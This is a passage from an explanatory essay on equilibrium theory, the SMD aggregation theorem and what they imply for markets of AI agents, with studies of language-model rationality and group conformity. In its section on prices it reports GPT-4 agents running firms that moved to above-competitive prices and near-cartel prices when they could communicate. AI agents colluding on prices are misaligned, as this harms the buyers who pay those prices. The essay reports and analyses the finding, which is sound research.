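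average of uᵢ(a, the others' choices) − average of uᵢ(everyone's choices) ≤ ε

where uᵢ is the player's payoff and the averages run over the rounds. Now treat the record of play as a probability distribution, with each combination of choices as likely as it was frequent. The inequality says that no player could gain more than ε by committing to one choice in advance while the others follow the record. That is the definition of an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, so vanishing regret brings average play close to the set of such equilibria.

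The SMD theorem shows that individual rationality puts no comparable restriction on total demand. Consumers' consistency conditions apply to separate budgets and can disappear when we add up the consumers' purchases, whereas the regret conditions all apply to the same record of play.

However, the guarantee allows a wide range of behaviour. In Andrade and colleagues' version of the Lorenz system, regret vanishes while play remains chaotic. Average outcomes can also differ from every Nash equilibrium. Suppose the winner of rock-paper-scissors earns 1, while the loser and tied players earn nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, players choose each move with equal probability, tie a third of the time and earn 1/3 each on average. If the six outcomes without a tie occur equally often, each player earns 1/2 on average. Any fixed move would have earned only 1/3, so neither player has any regret.

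Correlated equilibrium is a stricter concept. It requires that no player could gain by changing their choice after learning which one the record assigns to them. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules do converge to correlated equilibria. Robert Aumann argued that we should also expect rational players to play a correlated equilibrium, even if they don't learn by repetition. Hédoin (2016) writes in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that Aumann's argument depends on the controversial assumption that players start from the same beliefs.

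Some classes of games allow stronger guarantees. In games like matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, some learning rules do converge to Nash equilibrium. One of these rules takes a trial step before each real step, much like the price rule of Goktas and colleagues.

In a potential game, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who changes strategy alone. Suppose that ten drivers choose between two roads. The first takes n minutes when n drivers use it, and the second always takes 10. Measuring payoffs in minutes lost, the potential is

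(1 + 2 + … + n) + 10(10 − n)

A driver who moves to the first road changes her travel time from 10 to n + 1 minutes and changes the potential by the same amount. If drivers switch one at a time and only when they save time, the potential falls at every switch. The potential has finitely many values, so the switching must end at a Nash equilibrium, with nine or ten drivers on the first road.

The drivers behave as if they were jointly minimizing the potential, so it resembles a representative agent. It is an equally poor guide to their welfare. The group spends a total of 91 minutes travelling with nine drivers on the first road, but would spend only 75 with five on each road.

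## What follows for populations of AI agents

Debreu's proof requires only that each consumer follow a consistent rule that picks a bundle for every budget, so a consumer could be software as well as a person. Companies now sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user over many steps, usually with a large language model (LLM) deciding what to do next. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask how markets would work if such agents did much of people's buying and selling.

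Their discussion of prices starts from the welfare theorems, and experiments with language models have mostly tested individual consistency or particular market rules. Applying the SMD theorem to AI agents is therefore an inference from its mathematics. The inference is valid only if the agents choose consistently, take prices as given and have budgets of the kind the theorem assumes.

### Whether the agents choose consistently

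Economists can test a language model the way they test a person. They offer it a series of budgets, record its choices, and check them against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), Afriat's condition for a finite list of choices. The usual score is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To calculate it, we multiply every budget by a number e, at most 1, and then check which other bundles the buyer could have afforded. The CCEI is the largest e at which the choices are consistent. A score of 0.95 means some utility function explains the choices if we ignore alternatives that would have saved the buyer less than 5 percent of the budget.

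Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They had it divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, and repeated this 100 times for each of four pairs of goods. They also ran the experiment with 347 people in the United States. The table gives average scores.

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
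|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for another | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The rewording only changed how the prompt described prices, from units per point to points per unit. The budgets stayed the same, but the model's scores fell sharply. When the model divided money with another person under the new wording, it even tended to buy more of whichever payoff had become more expensive. People's scores also fell, but by less.

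Later models did better on the original kind of test. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 1.000 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 when the models divided points between risky assets. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 0.953 and 0.980. The smaller models became less consistent when they had to answer all 25 questions at once or choose from a list, but the larger ones didn't.

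These tests use only two goods, so any inconsistency shows up in some pair of choices. The tests therefore can't show whether a model would choose in a circle, as the buyer of tea, coffee and milk did. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) suggests testing models on richer problems, since they can answer far more questions than people can.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a different kind of test that does check for circular preferences. They asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, answering with a single letter. On a scale where 1 means no circular preferences, the models scored between 0.857 and 1. Their preferences were much less stable when a clearly worse third portfolio was added to the list. The addition should not have changed how strongly a model preferred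 one of the original portfolios to the other, but scores for this stability, on a similar scale, ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

The results are also weaker outside economics. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presented five models with moral dilemmas and found that 36 of the 60 sets of answers fitted a single ranking of principles. The model followed its ranking at least nine times out of ten in every comparison in only 8 sets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results of this kind depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

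Some models come close to maximizing a utility function in simple tasks with familiar wording, but they may not do so everywhere. Their lapses don't weaken the lesson of the SMD theorem. Rational agents can already produce almost any total demand, so dropping the assumption of rationality can't narrow the possibilities.

### Prices and budgets

An agent that shops for one household can reasonably treat prices as given, but an agent that sets prices can't. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 ran competing firms. Without communicating, the firms moved towards prices above the Bertrand equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its own price alone. When they could communicate, their prices came close to those of a cartel. Hadfield and Koh cite similar results for simpler learning algorithms. One explanation is that the algorithms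 explore too little to find lower prices that would be more profitable.

Whether the theorem applies to many copies of one model depends on who makes the decisions. Suppose one company's agents do 30 percent of the buying in a market. If each copy buys for its own user, it can ignore its tiny effect on the price. If the company tells them all to wait until the price falls, they act as one large buyer, and the theorem no longer applies to them.

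The theorem also assumes that each consumer's income comes from selling an endowment. An AI agent usually spends somebody else's money, but we can treat the user and the agent as a single consumer whose income comes from the user's work and property. An agent might also manage something it can sell, such as spare computing capacity.

If the user instead gives the agent a fixed sum, Chiappori and Ekeland's result on ordinary market demand applies. Near any given prices, total demand is nearly as unrestricted as in Debreu's theorem, but the result doesn't cover large price changes. Orderly demand can still be easier to achieve with fixed sums. If every agent has homothetic preferences and a fixed sum to spend, each agent's demand obeys the law of demand, and so does total demand, however much their tastes differ. This is no longer guaranteed if users change the sums whenever prices change.

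### What follows from individual rationality

Suppose every agent in a population passes every test of rationality and meets the other assumptions. Then, as long as no price is close to zero, their total excess demand must have the three basic properties, but nothing else about it follows without more information about the agents.

Testing the agents one by one therefore can't show that their total demand is consistent. Anna and Ben, for example, would each have a CCEI of 1. But their combined purchases, treated as one buyer's, would score 0.8, because each total would have cost 80 percent of their budget at the other prices. This is lower than most of GPT-3.5's average scores, even with reworded prices.

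Andrews proposes training models to be more consistent by penalizing them for the gap between their CCEI and 1. He notes that this wouldn't determine which utility function they maximize. So even if the training worked perfectly, it would place no further restriction on the total demand of a population of such models.

Giving every agent the same model wouldn't be enough to constrain their aggregate behaviour either, since Kirman and Koch showed that consumers with identical preferences but different wealth can produce almost any total demand.

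The theorem shows that suitable agents exist for any pattern of demand, but not how common they are, so it doesn't imply that populations of AI agents usually behave erratically. To estimate how common such agents are, we would need to know how preferences and budgets vary among real agents, and how the two are related.

A population of AI agents can still be predictable. If we know what each agent would buy at every price and where its budget comes from, we can add up the purchases to get total demand.

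### When money moves between groups

Suppose one group of agents writes software and spends 80 percent of its budget on computing and the rest on data. Another does market research and spends 20 percent on computing and the rest on data. Together the two groups have 100 to spend.

| Budgets of the software and research groups | Software group's spending on computing | Research group's spending on computing | Total |
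|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 80 and 20 | 64 | 4 | 68 |

At first, the population spends 50, half of its money, on computing. After the budgets change, it spends 68. If only 50 units of computing are available, their price rises from 1 to 1.36. An economist who replaced the population with one average agent would predict that spending on computing stays at 50, because the total budget is the same.

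Suppose the two groups have a combined budget of 100, of which the software group has b. The software group spends 80% of its budget on computing and the other group spends 20%, so total spending on computing is 0.8b + 0.2(100 − b), or 20 + 0.6b. Anyone who knows the two shares can predict how a transfer between the groups will change this total. But an average agent cannot represent the population, because the groups spend an extra dollar differently, which violates Gorman's condition.

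Ownership matters too, if budgets depend on prices. Suppose there are 50 units of computing and 50 of data, each data unit costs 1, and each group owns all of one good. Whichever group owns the computing, the market clears at a computing price of 1. Now a newcomer arrives who wants 5 units of computing at any price and pays for them with data. If the software group owns the computing, the price p must satisfy

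0.8 · 50p + 0.2 · 50 + 5p = 50p

so it doubles to 2. If the research group owns it, the condition is

0.8 · 50 + 0.2 · 50p + 5p = 50p

and the price rises only to about 1.14. The reason is the same as when Carla owned the apples.

### Copies of one model

The two groups in this example could run on the same model with different instructions. Wang and colleagues found that giving a model a persona, such as an occupation, didn't significantly change its consistency but did change its preferences. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled very differently depending on how rich or poor its persona was. The evidence on consistency is mixed, however. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning specialist roles made models substantially less consistent.

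For predicting demand, the consumer is the model together with its instructions and budget. Copies with similar instructions may resemble one another more than people do. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's estimated preferences varied much less between runs than people's did between individuals. If copies also spend an extra dollar the same way, whatever their budgets, their total demand behaves like that of one consumer.

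Similarity also has a cost, because copies can share mistakes. Hadfield and Koh consider agents that misjudge what their users want. They argue that these errors don't distort market prices if each consumer has little effect on prices and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Suppose 10,000 agents each spend too much or too little on some good, with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error is only 0.1. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, it is

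10 · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10,000)

With a correlation of just 0.1, this is about 3.2, and adding more agents hardly reduces it.

Differences between models could also matter. Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's risk aversion and found that the highest estimate was nearly four times the lowest. Their estimates imply that, given a choice between a portfolio with an expected return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent and another with 12 and 30 percent, Qwen 3 (8B) would choose the riskier one about 73 percent of the time and Ministral 3 about 40 percent. If many investors switched from one model to the other, demand for risky assets could change even though no investor's own preferences had. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, so developers can change such defaults on purpose.

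### Inspecting and simulating agents

Economists seldom know what people would buy at prices that never occur, but they can ask an AI agent as often as they like. Buchanan and Foster could even read the numerical scores that open models gave each option before choosing. With access to all the agents in a market, a researcher could ask what each would buy or sell at many different prices, add up the answers and estimate total excess demand directly. Testing 1,000 kinds of agent at 200 price vectors would take 200,000 queries.

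Such a simulation still has limits. Continuity alone doesn't determine demand between the tested prices, so the researcher also needs some idea of how quickly demand can change. The wording has to match what agents will see in use, because GPT-3.5 was much less consistent when the same prices were described differently. In a real market, the agents may belong to competing companies that keep their instructions private.

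The SMD theorem shows that consistent individual choices don't tightly restrict total demand. Predicting it therefore depends on knowing the agents' preferences and budgets, which may be easier to find out for software than for people.

### Groups that settle on a convention

When AI agents respond to one another as well as to prices, their interaction is another reason a group can behave unlike its members. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with a naming game. Agents meet in pairs, and each chooses one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers up to five of its own recent meetings and knows nothing about the rest of the group.

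Flint and colleagues used four models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and eleven pairs of words. An agent that remembers five meetings can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing each word for every memory, then simulated the meetings with these probabilities. The results closely matched those from running the models directly. In most comparisons between models, all 24 agents in a group were copies of one model, and each simulation ran 1,000 times.

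Some groups strengthened their members' initial preference, and others developed a preference when their members had none. GPT-4o, for example, had no initial preference between "White" and "African". As the groups grew, the share that settled on "African" rose from 63 percent to 100 percent. Groups could also reverse their members' preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

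A simplified calculation shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose an agent acting alone chooses word A 60 percent of the time. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches words with probability 0.3, and one that said B switches with probability 0.2. After a match, neither agent switches.

| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 6 | 31% |
| 24 | 1% |

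More agents start with A than with B, but they also give up A more easily. In a small group, everyone may agree before this affects the outcome. In a large group, there are so many mismatches that the group nearly always settles on B. A test of one agent with an empty memory would measure the 60 percent chance of starting with A, but not how easily the agent switches.

In the study, larger groups were generally more predictable, and above some size they always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. However, large Llama groups often failed to agree on a word for two of the word pairs. An equation for infinitely large groups explained both results. So the group's behaviour could be predicted from complete information about individual responses, but not from first choices alone.

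A version of the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that the simulated groups ranged from two agents to a million. He adds that the researchers use "bias" to mean the gap between what agents prefer alone and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values. They studied only groups of identical models in a deliberately simple setting.

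*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found a related effect of size in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups got larger, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to weaken.

### Markets of language-model agents

Market experiments come closer to the subject of the SMD theorem, though they don't test it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated Vernon Smith's classic 1962 design, in which buyers and sellers trade one good through a double auction. Prices didn't reliably converge to the competitive equilibrium, and they converged less well than in markets of people. Behaviour also varied widely between model families, and between buyers and sellers.

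Income effects can't explain this failure, because Smith's design, like Gode and Sunder's markets, has none. The difficulty must lie in how the models bid and respond to offers. Gode and Sunder's random programs did well in a similar market, so more sophisticated traders don't necessarily make a market work better.

*Market-Bench* (2026) has several types of good, and a few of its 20 competing agents captured most of the gains. But it fixed the mix of simulated buyers in advance, with 40 percent seeking low prices, 30 percent ethical products, 20 percent fashionable ones and 10 percent quality. It also used only one market configuration, lasting six rounds. An experiment on the SMD problem would need several goods and agents whose incomes depend on prices, and it would have to vary who owns what while keeping preferences the same.

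### Theories of an economy of agents

Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make it easier to search for goods and compare prices, which would bring real markets closer to the ideal exchange economy. This might remove many practical obstacles to trade, but the SMD problem would remain because it arises even in the ideal economy. They also warn against assuming that AI agents behave like people. Evidence about one generation of models may not apply to the next, and small differences from human behaviour can have large effects in equilibrium.

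In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues divide failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and list destabilizing dynamics among the factors that make failures more likely. Scarf's economy would be an example of such dynamics, although no consumer in it is trying to harm or collude with another.

*A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (Garnier, 2026) applies general equilibrium theory directly to teams of AI agents. A central program called the orchestrator assigns work to specialized agents, routing tasks between them to balance quality, speed and cost. In the model, the agents are firms that supply work, and the orchestrator is the only consumer.

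Having one consumer removes the problem of adding up different consumers' demands. The firms don't bring it back, because a firm that takes prices as given and maximizes profit has no income effects. If it supplies y at prices p and y' at prices p', then p · y ≥ p · y' and p' · y' ≥ p' · y. Adding these inequalities gives

(p' − p) · (y' − y) ≥ 0

so on balance its supply moves in the same direction as prices. The same inequality holds for the total supply of any number of firms.

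Garnier still needs to assume that each round of adjustment brings any two possible states of the system closer together. This ensures that there is a unique resting point and that the system always reaches it. If the condition fails, he suggests making the orchestrator favour the highest-scoring route less strongly. His definition of equilibrium requires the orchestrator's best choice, but this rule gives every route some chance of selection, so the resting point need not match that choice exactly.

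*Agentic Hives* (Garnier, 2026) describes a system in which the number of agents can also change and the orchestrator acts as a Walrasian auctioneer for computing resources. Garnier argues that several equilibria can exist if different kinds of agent make one another more productive and larger groups are no less productive per agent. For example, planning agents may be worth adding only if there are already many coding agents, and coding agents only if there are already many planning agents. Several equilibria can exist even when the whole system has a single objective, so their cause differs from that of the SMD theorem.

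The aggregation problem would return if an orchestrator served many users, each with their own budget and goals. The users would then be the consumers, and their total demand could depend on how money was divided among them, no matter how well the agents carried out their instructions.
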